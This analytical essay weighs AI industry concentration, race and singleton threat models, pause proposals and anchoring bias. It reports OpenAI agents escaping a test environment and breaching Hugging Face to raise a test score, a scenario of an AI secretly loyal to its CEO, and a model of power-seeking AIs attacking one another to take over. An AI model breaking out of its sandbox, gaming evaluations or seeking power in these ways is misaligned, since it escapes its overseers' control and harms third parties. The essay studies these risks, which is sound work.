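On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which included data on how much its own AI was speeding up its research. The company reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code. In a poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median guess was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

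Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of making the code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't show that real training runs could speed up as much.

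Claude was less impressive at deciding what to do. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked several models for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the suggestions of the best model from November 2025 to the researcher's choices 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The 20% figure is a better guide to whether Claude could replace a good researcher.

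Anthropic then described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps for lack of chips or electricity, and today's AI abilities spread through the economy. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development while people choose the directions and judge the results. In the third, AI systems design their own successors without people. Anthropic considered the stall unlikely and thought things were heading toward the second future.

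The difference between the second and third futures comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applied to its own organization. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose AI does 80% of research ten times as fast. Research as a whole is then 3.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 5 times as fast, because people still do the other 20%. Anthropic had already run into this limit, since its engineers could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. If AI takes over the last 20% as well, the limit disappears, and the speed of research depends on the supply of computing power.

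Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company measuring its own product. In September the company's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

### Why a lead of a few months might grow

Cotra observed that the leading companies were close together, but she worried that a single company could pull far ahead. She argued that if AI enormously accelerates AI research, the same gap in months becomes a much larger gap in capability.

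The length of the software tasks that AI can complete gives a rough idea of the effect. Anthropic reported that it had been doubling about every seven months and later about every four. For a company three months ahead, the advantage in task length is

2^(3/7) ≈ 1.3 at the old pace, and 2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7 at the new one.

Customers might hardly notice either. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same three months would amount to a factor of 8 (2³), and if it fell to two weeks, a factor of about 64. This adds a measured trend to Bostrom's 2014 argument, although nobody has measured doubling times that short.

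Cotra described two ways a company might use such an advantage. Its AI might be secretly loyal to the chief executive while the army and police come to depend on it for protection against other AI. Or the company might keep its AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the American military. She thought that keeping several companies at a similar level would help in principle, but a closer race leaves each of them less time for safety. She preferred two rules, both of which need an outside inspector. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, and train their models to obey the law rather than the company.

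The main reply is that automated researchers need more than ideas. They have to run experiments, which require chips, and nobody can build chip factories and power stations as quickly as software. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite sceptics who make a similar point about the wider economy, where even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. They also cite analysts who expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes "Not much" among the possible consequences of AGI, partly because bottlenecks might slow progress and competitors might soon catch up.

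But a shortage of computing power slows everyone, especially those who have the least. Segal points out that if AI speeds up its own development and still needs huge amounts of power and capital, the countries that are behind may never catch up. James Tillman made a related argument in November in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*. Early reasoning models improved with more computing power per problem only up to the amount used in training, but some newer ones keep improving well beyond it. A company can therefore put an enormous amount of computing power into one very valuable problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train AI, without having trained on many problems of that size. Tillman expected developers to race one another by using computing power this way.

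All three leaders can buy huge numbers of chips, so the computing limit is a good reason to doubt that one of them would leave the other two behind within weeks. But it gives little reason to expect Meituan to keep up with them.

### A change of view between December and spring

In December 2025 the economics blogger Noah Smith wondered whether AI would be vitally important but not very profitable, like airlines or solar power, because competition would keep prices close to costs. The economist Jason Furman had similarly written that the leading edge of AI "has become fiercely competitive". By the spring of 2026 Smith was considering the opposite outcome. His Noahpinion post *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* describes a future in which a small number of people control most of the economy's purchasing power and, at the extreme, hold all the power in the world.

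Three things had changed in between. Coding agents had started to earn a lot of money, most of it from businesses, and Smith thought Anthropic had probably overtaken OpenAI in revenue or soon would. Meta and xAI, recently at or near the frontier, no longer seemed able to keep up with those two. And Anthropic had held back its new model, Mythos, because it was too good at hacking.

Smith used the third to argue that each side in cybersecurity needs a model at least as good as its opponent's, so neither can settle for a cheap one. Even if attackers never get the best model, defenders have to pay for it to find their own weak points before attackers do. He expected the same pressure in other contests, such as lawsuits, financial trading and advertising, and thought it would protect the leaders' profits.

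Some of these changes are better evidence about the future than others. High revenue from coding agents showed that customers would pay for AI, but it also gives other companies a reason to enter the business. The retreat of Meta and xAI showed only who was ahead that spring. Smith counted Google among the fast followers, but by November Gul placed it in the leading group. They may have been using different measures, since Smith was writing about the business of renting out models, but "two giants" described one season at best. The argument about contests requires the best model to be clearly better than the next one, whichever company makes it, so the argument is weaker when lead times are short.

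Smith said a competitive, low-margin industry was still possible, and that Google and the Chinese developers might catch up if progress slowed. He gave no probability in the post, and he presented extreme inequality as one more worry alongside engineered viruses, lost jobs and hostile superintelligence. The scenario certainly became more salient to him. He also called the Mythos episode another reason to expect a few companies to make large profits, which suggests he found the scenario more likely too.

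He is the clearest example of a writer whose fears followed the market, and he said so. Cotra described nearly the opposite market, with three companies close together and their chatbots fairly interchangeable, and still concluded that one of the companies might overpower a state. Her scenario depends on an explosion in AI research, while a lasting advantage in a profitable business would be enough for his.

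### Who might end up in control

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, estimated a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend, so it excludes futures in which AI itself takes over.

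To get an overall probability, a reader has to multiply by the chance that both assumptions hold. Someone who gives superintelligence this century 80%, and solved alignment 50% if it comes, would arrive at

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23 ≈ 0.09, or about 9%.

Heads of government are involved in most of the 23%. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes through a company leader account for only about 8 of the 23 percentage points. These include scenarios like the one Rose Hadshar described for 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, in which the executives of a single AI company come to dominate the United States and eventually the world.

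The figure is low mainly because, as nonplus argues, the company's own government could notice the growing threat and step in. Events in 2026 give more reason to think that officials would step in than that they would notice the threat. When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, even though the military was using Claude in its operations in Iran. But Segal, who recounts the dispute, also warns that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could catch governments unprepared. A company that kept its best system to itself, as in Cotra's second story, would be even harder to monitor. A reader of Cotra's essay replied that the opposite danger was likelier, and that the government would probably take partial or full control of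 the AI companies.

As nonplus acknowledges, the estimates are rough. The ranges are wide, and the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model built on more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can help keep guesses consistent with one another without making them better informed. The order of the routes is probably more useful than the percentages.

If the order is right, the number of AI companies matters less than the debate about monopoly suggests. More American competitors would make it harder for one chief executive to seize power, but would do little about an autocracy that pulls ahead or a president who can pressure all of them, which was also a weakness of the remedies Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2025.

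### Proposals to slow down together

In the same year, the leading companies began to discuss slowing down by agreement. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. OpenAI took a different position in a report published the day before, writing that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must decide the rules (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

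Then some of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late July, employees of the leading companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but it did not ask for a pause. The statement had 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and they included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder reported that the statement asked for these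 tools because every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

Amodei's September essay turned this into a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
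3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, reported that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. Martin described a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't exploit it. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so they faced pressure from investors not to slow down. In November Amodei added principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

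The fears behind these proposals were mostly about losing control of AI, and only partly about who would own it. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagining agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and form "autonomous digital corporations, or even societies". His scenario is multipolar, even though OpenAI is one of the three companies at the top of a concentrated industry.

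The remedy, however, clearly depends on how few companies there are. If each company independently has a 95% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them keep an agreement is 81% for four companies (0.95⁴) and 21% for thirty (0.95³⁰). But having few companies is not enough. In March 2023, when the open letter asked for a pause, OpenAI was the only company with a model like GPT-4, and nobody paused. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because those models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, whereas current ones are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He changed his view because of what AI can now do, and the small number of leaders only makes his plan easier to carry out.

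Such an agreement can gain no more time than the length of the leaders' head start if the followers don't slow down. Suppose the leaders are six months ahead and slow to half speed while everyone else continues as before. The followers catch up after twelve months, in which the leaders have made six months of progress instead of twelve. If the leaders stop completely, the followers catch up after six months. Either way, the leaders have delayed their own progress by six months. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, which a nine-month lead can't provide unless Chinese developers slow down as well, whether by agreement, because they lack chips, or because they rely on copying the leaders. His plan therefore combines talks with China and continued export controls.

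The Trump administration objected to slowing down on the grounds that China would not do the same. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," someone at the Treasury said, according to Axios. It would also be hard to check whether China had paused. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues had expected satellites to spot a large AI project easily, but Anthropic thinks training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Satellite images can reveal a data center, but they don't show whether its owner is training a new model or serving customers.

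Some people who wanted AI to slow down also objected. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a handful of unregulated companies racing for customers and investors was likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that race, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. An agreement among the leaders to limit progress could also protect their position, especially if it came with rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. That would make Smith's worry more serious.

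On 29 September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed what they called a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

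## How well today's AI market predicts tomorrow's

The present structure of the AI industry is evidence about the future only to the extent that it lasts. The number of leading companies and the gaps between them matter for threat models if those companies will probably still lead when AI starts doing its own research. A threat model based on the companies' current order will soon be out of date if that order changes every few months.

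### Who has led since 2014

No single measure of which developer led covers the whole period. Until 2023, developers tested their systems on such different tasks that any overall ranking is a matter of judgment. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market for large language models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) judged that OpenAI had led in language models since it released GPT-1 in 2018, and that DeepMind had led in other areas of advanced AI over the previous decade. OpenAI's clearest lead in those years, measured by model size, was with GPT-3 and lasted about a year.

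The record is much better from March 2023 onward. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models that reason before they answer, so seven points is about six months of progress at that pace. Models without this reasoning step had improved by about 6 points a year.

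The table lists every change of leader up to mid-August 2026, based on Epoch AI's scores. Lead time is how long another developer took to release a model that scored at least as high. A developer counts as close if its best model was within seven points of the new leader's on the date the lead changed.

| Date | New leader and model | Points above the previous best | Lead time in months | Close developers, including the leader |
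|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | – | 11.6 | 1 |
| February 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3 |
| April 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3 |
| June 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI, o1-mini | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2 |
| March 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 3 |
| November 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 0.8 | 5 |
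| December 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | More than 2 | 2 |

The lead changed hands nine times in a little over three years. OpenAI still held it for 86% of the time between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, because whenever it fell behind, it regained first place within three months.

Most of the changes are also too small to be sure of. The margins of error for the old and new leaders overlap in eight of the nine, and the exception is o1-mini. Lead times are just as sensitive to small differences. By the central scores, OpenAI's o3 led for seven months, but xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it in less than three months.

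The number of close developers has been even less stable. On January 1 of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the count was two, one and three. On September 1 of the same years, it was seven, five and six. A forecaster who looked only at the January counts might have worried about a singleton, while one who looked only at the September counts might have worried about a crowded race.

A single release can make that much difference. On September 11, 2024, seven developers were close to the leader, and the next day o1-mini cut the number to two. Korinek and Vipra took their snapshot of the market on the day of that release. They used a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers, and where a model that is Δ points ahead wins with probability

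1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

OpenAI, in first place, was 50 points ahead of Meta, in fifth, so people would have preferred OpenAI's answer to Meta's only 57% of the time. Korinek and Vipra described competition as fierce. They noted that 14 companies had overtaken the original GPT-4, and that many observers expected OpenAI to pull ahead again soon. In their first draft, a year earlier, they had described a market with one clear leader.

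### How the answer depends on the measure

Other measures would have put different companies in the lead. In November 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were tied on the same leaderboard, followed by xAI, the Chinese company 01.AI and Anthropic, according to Princeton's summary of a talk by Korinek (2025). On Epoch AI's index at the time, OpenAI led, followed by Anthropic and then Google.

At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which both sold products based on OpenAI's models, received 69% of spending on generative AI, and Google received 7%, according to figures that Korinek and Vipra reproduce. The whole market was worth about $3 billion that year and would soon be many times larger, so these shares were a weak guide to later ones.

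Sources disagree about whether the lead has changed hands between countries. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. But Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News* reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index showed American and Chinese models trading first place several times. A forecaster could find support for either answer about whether American leadership is secure, depending on which index they chose.

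The gap between leaders and followers has been steadier. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. Epoch AI found the best open-weight models about three months behind in October 2025, and in May 2026 it put their average lag since January at four months.

These averages hide differences between skills and between types of test. In the autumn of 2026, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity and about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* estimated a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers can tune their models to public tests, which would make followers look closer than they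 are. For forecasting dangerous capabilities, the private tests and the cybersecurity results are probably more useful than the overall average.

A gap measured in months can also look very different from a gap in ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, ranked third in the world on one independent index a day after its release. On Epoch AI's index, it matched a level that OpenAI had passed more than four months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a similar case from June. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the independent index, which OpenAI had reached only 3.4 months before, but Anthropic's best model had already reached 60.

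Most estimates place followers three to ten months behind the leading developer. That range is wide, but it has been a better guide from one year to the next than the leader's identity or the number of developers close behind. It is therefore the best single fact about today's market to use in a forecast. But the estimates cover about three years, and AI did a substantial share of AI research only towards the end of that period.

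### Why the market might concentrate

A developer pays only once to train a model, however many people use it. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI charged about $1 for every 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) that its main model produced, which was probably close to the cost of producing them. The company with the most customers can therefore have the lowest training cost per customer. It can also save by serving many industries with the same model, which can handle travel plans, computer code and health advice.

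A little arithmetic shows what this does to the number of competitors. Suppose customers spend S a year, a share m of that is left after running costs, and every competitor has to spend F a year on training. The number of equal-sized companies that can cover their costs is

n = mS / F.

To use invented figures, if sales (S) are $40 billion, the margin (m) is 50% and each company's costs (F) are $2 billion, the market has room for ten companies. Computing costs for the largest models had been roughly tripling each year when Korinek and Vipra wrote. If F triples and S doubles every year, there is room for only two companies after three years. If S quadruples every year instead, there is room for 23. Korinek and Vipra did not know whether costs or sales would grow faster. The answer can also change with investors' mood, since companies may base their spending on sales they only hope to make.

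Data and talent add to the leaders' advantage. Large technology companies have emails, searches and videos that nobody else can train on, while outsiders are losing access to public text. By one count, 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawlers. Skilled researchers prefer employers with enough chips for ambitious work, so new companies have to pay extra to hire them.

Companies can also use a strong position in one business to gain one in another. Economists call this vertical integration when one business supplies the other. A company that owns data centers, a popular office program and an AI model can give its model cheaper computing and offer it to everyone who uses the office program. Even the independent laboratories depended on such companies for money. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic.

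Korinek and Vipra also thought that recursive self-improvement might widen the leader's advantage, as long as further progress did not become harder too quickly. They cited I. J. Good for the idea, as Yudkowsky had.

Moggi (2026) goes further in *The AI Regime* and argues that concentration is built into the technology. As long as developers improve AI mainly by using more computing power, the advantage goes to whoever can buy the most, and it accumulates. The argument is convincing while that premise holds, but the premise describes a research method, and researchers change their methods. Reasoning models were one such change, and within about four months DeepSeek had used the new method to overtake OpenAI's first versions.

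### Why competitors keep catching up

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the opposite case. It accepts that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but argues that training an equally good one six months later is cheap. One reason is that training methods become more efficient. Another is that each further improvement at the frontier requires a much larger increase in computing power than the last, so a company that spends a fraction as much ends up only slightly behind. Customers can then buy a nearly equivalent product at a far lower price, and the leader has only a few months to earn back its costs.

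They also doubt that having more users gives a company a lasting advantage in data. Developers now improve models largely by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. This depends on how well engineers design the problems, not on how many people chat with the model. Korinek and Vipra had already observed that chatbots differ from social networks because one user gains little when others join. A business can fairly easily replace one model with a similar one, though many people stay with what they know.

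The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) tracks this competition, counting 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% in the same period. The number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years. A developer usually keeps such a position for only a few months.

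But the OECD does not conclude that the market will stay competitive. It points to the concentrated supply of chips and cloud computing. Nvidia had about 90% of the graphics chip market in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The five largest American technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025, and forecasters expected them to invest $660 billion in 2026. The OECD also notes that search engines and social media became concentrated in a similar way, as a few companies gained control of what others needed.

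Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, so they and the OECD disagree less than it seems. AI developers can compete fiercely while depending on the same few suppliers of chips and cloud computing. For threat models, the supply of chips may matter more than the market for chatbots, because it determines who could run millions of AI systems as researchers.

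### What happened to other young industries

Having many firms today is weak evidence that an industry will have many later. In *Firm Survival and the Evolution of Oligopoly* (2002), the economist Steven Klepper used four American industries, including cars, to study shakeouts, in which a young industry loses most of its firms. About 270 companies made cars in the United States in 1909, and only nine were left by 1941.

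Klepper's explanation resembles the argument about training costs. An improvement that saves $10 per car is worth $1 million a year to a company that makes 100,000 cars and $10,000 to one that makes 1,000. The larger company can therefore afford much more research, which lowers its costs and lets it grow further. As prices fall, small companies leave and new ones stop entering. Early entrants have an advantage because they have had longer to grow.

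American laser makers avoided a shakeout for about three decades, largely because different uses needed different lasers, so a company could survive by serving one part of the market. AI looks more like the car industry in this respect, since the same general model can serve most uses. But small models that run on phones, or models for classified government work, might still support separate groups of companies.

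Korinek and Vipra thought AI might repeat the history of digital platforms, where many companies lost money for years in the hope of being the survivor. They saw early signs of this in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid the company $650 million for a license, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a crash like those in the history of the railroads could let dominant companies absorb their rivals, leaving power more concentrated than it was during the boom.

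But the number of developers was still rising in 2026, and the shakeout among carmakers took about thirty years. If AI takes over AI research within a few years, the industry may never reach the stage Klepper described. A financial crash could also reduce the number of companies much sooner. History therefore gives us reason to expect fewer companies eventually, but it is little help in predicting how many there will be when the number matters most to the singleton and race scenarios.

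### When the same lag becomes decisive

Even a perfect forecast of the market would not show how much power its leader could gain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether the future will contain one dominant superintelligence or several. Goldstein also co-wrote the essay against natural monopoly, and the two works show how much the importance of the same few months' lead can vary.

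In their simplest model there are two power-seeking AIs. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defense as soon as it can. Let T be the length of each AI's takeoff, L the second AI's lag, A the time needed to plan and carry out an attack, and D the time needed to prepare a defense. The first AI attacks at time T + A, and the second is ready at time L + T + D. T cancels, so the attack succeeds if

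A < L + D.

Suppose an attack takes 150 days, a defense takes 75, and the second AI is 51 days behind. Its defense is ready after 51 + 75 = 126 days, 24 days before the attack, so both AIs survive. Now suppose both can plan and act one and a half times as fast, while the lag stays at 51 days. The attack takes 100 days and the defense 50. The second AI's defense would be ready after 51 + 50 = 101 days, one day too late, and the first AI takes over.

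Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein present these figures in the opposite order to argue that giving AIs fewer resources could prevent a takeover by slowing them down. The lag is 51 days in both situations, so a market analyst would describe both as close competition.

The result depends on the lag staying the same while everything else speeds up. If the second AI's developers also moved one and a half times as fast, the lag would shrink to 34 days, the defense would be ready after 84 days, and the attack would fail again. Assuming a fixed lag is close to the mistake Kokotajlo found in his 2019 argument, when he asked whether a lead measured in years would survive a general acceleration. Present lags can't show whether the lag will shrink as development speeds up, because that depends on whether followers will have the leader's discoveries and enough chips to use them.

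Having many close competitors may not help either. If preparing a defense takes longer than attacking, the first AI to attack wins even if its competitors are equally advanced. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this is fairly likely, at least in cyberattacks where neither side has invested much, because an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. They say heavy investment might favor defenders, who could eventually find and repair nearly every weakness. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a small example of the attacker's advantage. An open-weight model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack.

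The model has only two AIs, an attack either succeeds completely or fails, and neither side can bargain. In a more elaborate version, the first AI also weighs what it would lose if an attack failed, such as trade with the other AIs or safety from retaliation. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that this loss may grow with the number of AIs, in which case a crowded market would offer some protection after all. The model also leaves out human governments, which have armies and control the electricity supply.

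The lag might also grow if leading companies stopped selling their best models, because followers learn from those models. The OECD lists selective access to the most capable models as a risk to competition. Anthropic held back Mythos in 2026 for a different reason, but the decision showed that a leading company could keep its best model from most customers and still do well.

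## Evidence or anchoring: comparing the seven cases

A researcher who changes a threat model after looking at the market may be reasoning well or badly, and the change can look the same either way. Whether the reasoning is sound depends on the size of the change. The market justifies some change, and anything beyond that needs another reason.

### How far the market should move a credence

The likelihood ratio fixes the justified amount. It compares how probable an observation is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. To update, a forecaster multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio:

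new odds = old odds × P(observation if true) / P(observation if false).

Imagine a forecaster who gives a 40% credence to an eventual singleton and then sees that the AI market is competitive. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) The forecaster thinks today's market would look competitive with probability 0.7 if a singleton were coming, and 0.8 if not. Odds of 40 to 60 are 0.667, so the new odds are

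0.667 × 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.583,

or a credence of about 37%. The observation hardly matters, because a fast takeoff could turn a close race into a rout within months, so competition today is almost as likely in either case.

Another forecaster also starts at 40% but expects any future singleton to grow out of a lead that is already visible, and so gives a competitive market a probability of only 0.3 if a singleton is coming. The new odds are 0.667 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.25, or a credence of 20%. Both forecasters' arithmetic is correct, but they disagree about how strong the evidence from today's market is, which depends on how long market positions last and whether self-improving AI would overturn them.

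Nobody can look these probabilities up. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters of unusual events never have a clearly correct set of past cases to learn from, so they choose one by intuition. They would reach different answers about AI by comparing it with carmakers, search engines or nuclear powers. The test therefore can't establish that an update was right, but it can show what a forecaster must believe for it to be right. Someone who lowers the probability of a singleton from 40% to 15% after seeing a competitive market has used a likelihood ratio of about 0.26, which means believing that such a market is nearly four times as likely without a singleton ahead as with one. Others can then ask the forecaster to defend that belief.

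The arithmetic also requires updating in both directions. In the first example, a concentrated market would have had a probability of 0.3 if a singleton were coming and 0.2 if not, so seeing a concentrated market should have raised the credence in a singleton from 40% to 50%. A forecaster who treats competition as reassuring but dismisses concentration as temporary is not following the evidence.

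Repetition causes a different error. Ten articles about the same competitive market amount to roughly one observation. If the first forecaster counted them as ten independent observations, they would apply the ratio of 0.875 ten times and their credence would fall to 15%.

### Anchoring in the laboratory

The best-known anchoring experiment used a starting point that contained no information. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw the wheel land on 10 and 45 among those who saw it land on 65. A spin has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the two medians should have been about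 the same. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Later researchers have confirmed that anchoring exists, but its size varies a lot. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated four questions from a 1995 anchoring study, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. They found the effect on all four questions in each of 36 groups, with 6,344 members in total. On average, high and low anchors moved the answers apart by 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, depending on the question.

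*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a smaller but still large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect seemed weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number or when participants had an incentive to be accurate. *Anchoring in Economics*, which pooled 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something, found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

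Tversky and Kahneman also described a bias that may matter more for threat models, because these are stories as well as numbers. They asked people how many different committees of two they could form from ten people, and the median answer was 70. For committees of eight, it was 20. The correct answer is 45 for both, because every choice of two people to serve is also a choice of eight to leave out. But several separate pairs are easy to picture, while any two groups of eight drawn from ten people must overlap. People had judged frequency by how easily examples came to mind. They may judge how likely a catastrophe is in the same way, and a race is easier to picture when two companies launch rival chatbots in the same week.

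### From the wheel to the market

Unlike a wheel of fortune, a market is informative, so being influenced by it is an error only when the influence is excessive. The weaker results for random numbers suggest that people are more affected by anchors that seem relevant, but in a real forecast some of that effect is justified.

Experiments on extrapolation come closer. In one that Tversky and Kahneman cite, participants read descriptions of a student teacher's practice lesson. Some rated the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the ratings, although participants surely knew that one lesson reveals little about a career. A forecaster who describes the market of 2040 by describing today's would make the same mistake.

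Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, measured overreaction to recent values more exactly. Their participants saw 40 values from a random series and then forecast the next ones for 40 rounds. The series differed in persistence, the share of a departure from the average that should be expected to remain one period later. With a persistence of 0.6, a value 20 points above average should lead to a forecast 12 points above. Participants forecast as if the persistence were 0.85, which gives 17. When the true persistence was zero, making the latest value useless for forecasting, they forecast as if it were 0.45.

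The error was larger for less persistent series and for forecasts further ahead. MIT students who understood this type of series made it too. It shrank when participants had to click on the value from ten periods earlier before forecasting, which suggests they otherwise paid too much attention to the latest value. If the result carries over to AI, forecasters should be misled most by whatever changes fastest, such as the number of companies close to the leader, and less by the steadier gap between leaders and followers.

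Professional forecasters may have a similar bias, but economists dispute the evidence. Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices*, studied forecasts of monthly American economic data, such as retail sales, from the early 1990s to 2006. They concluded that the average forecast gave about 30% too much weight to recent values. If sales were flat last month and the evidence supported a forecast of 1% growth, the average forecast would be about 0.7%. Bond traders apparently knew about the bias, since interest rates reacted only to the part of each surprise that it could not explain. In the journal version, Campbell and Sharpe (2009) acknowledged that forecasters' strategic incentives could produce the same pattern.

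Hess and Orbe (2013), in *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts*, replied that the test gives misleading results when analysts use more information than it assumes, and that correcting the forecasts for the supposed bias did not improve them. This is a serious objection, because removing a real bias should help. Economists had about a decade or more of monthly forecasts with known outcomes, and still could not agree on whether the experts had anchored. There is far less evidence for judging the AI cases, because there are only seven episodes and the forecast catastrophe has not happened.

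A group can also behave differently from its members. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, by Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, found that individual professional forecasters typically overreact to their own news, while their average forecast reacts too little to the news they receive as a group. A few essays whose views shift with the market therefore don't show that the whole field's views have shifted.

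### How large the error might be

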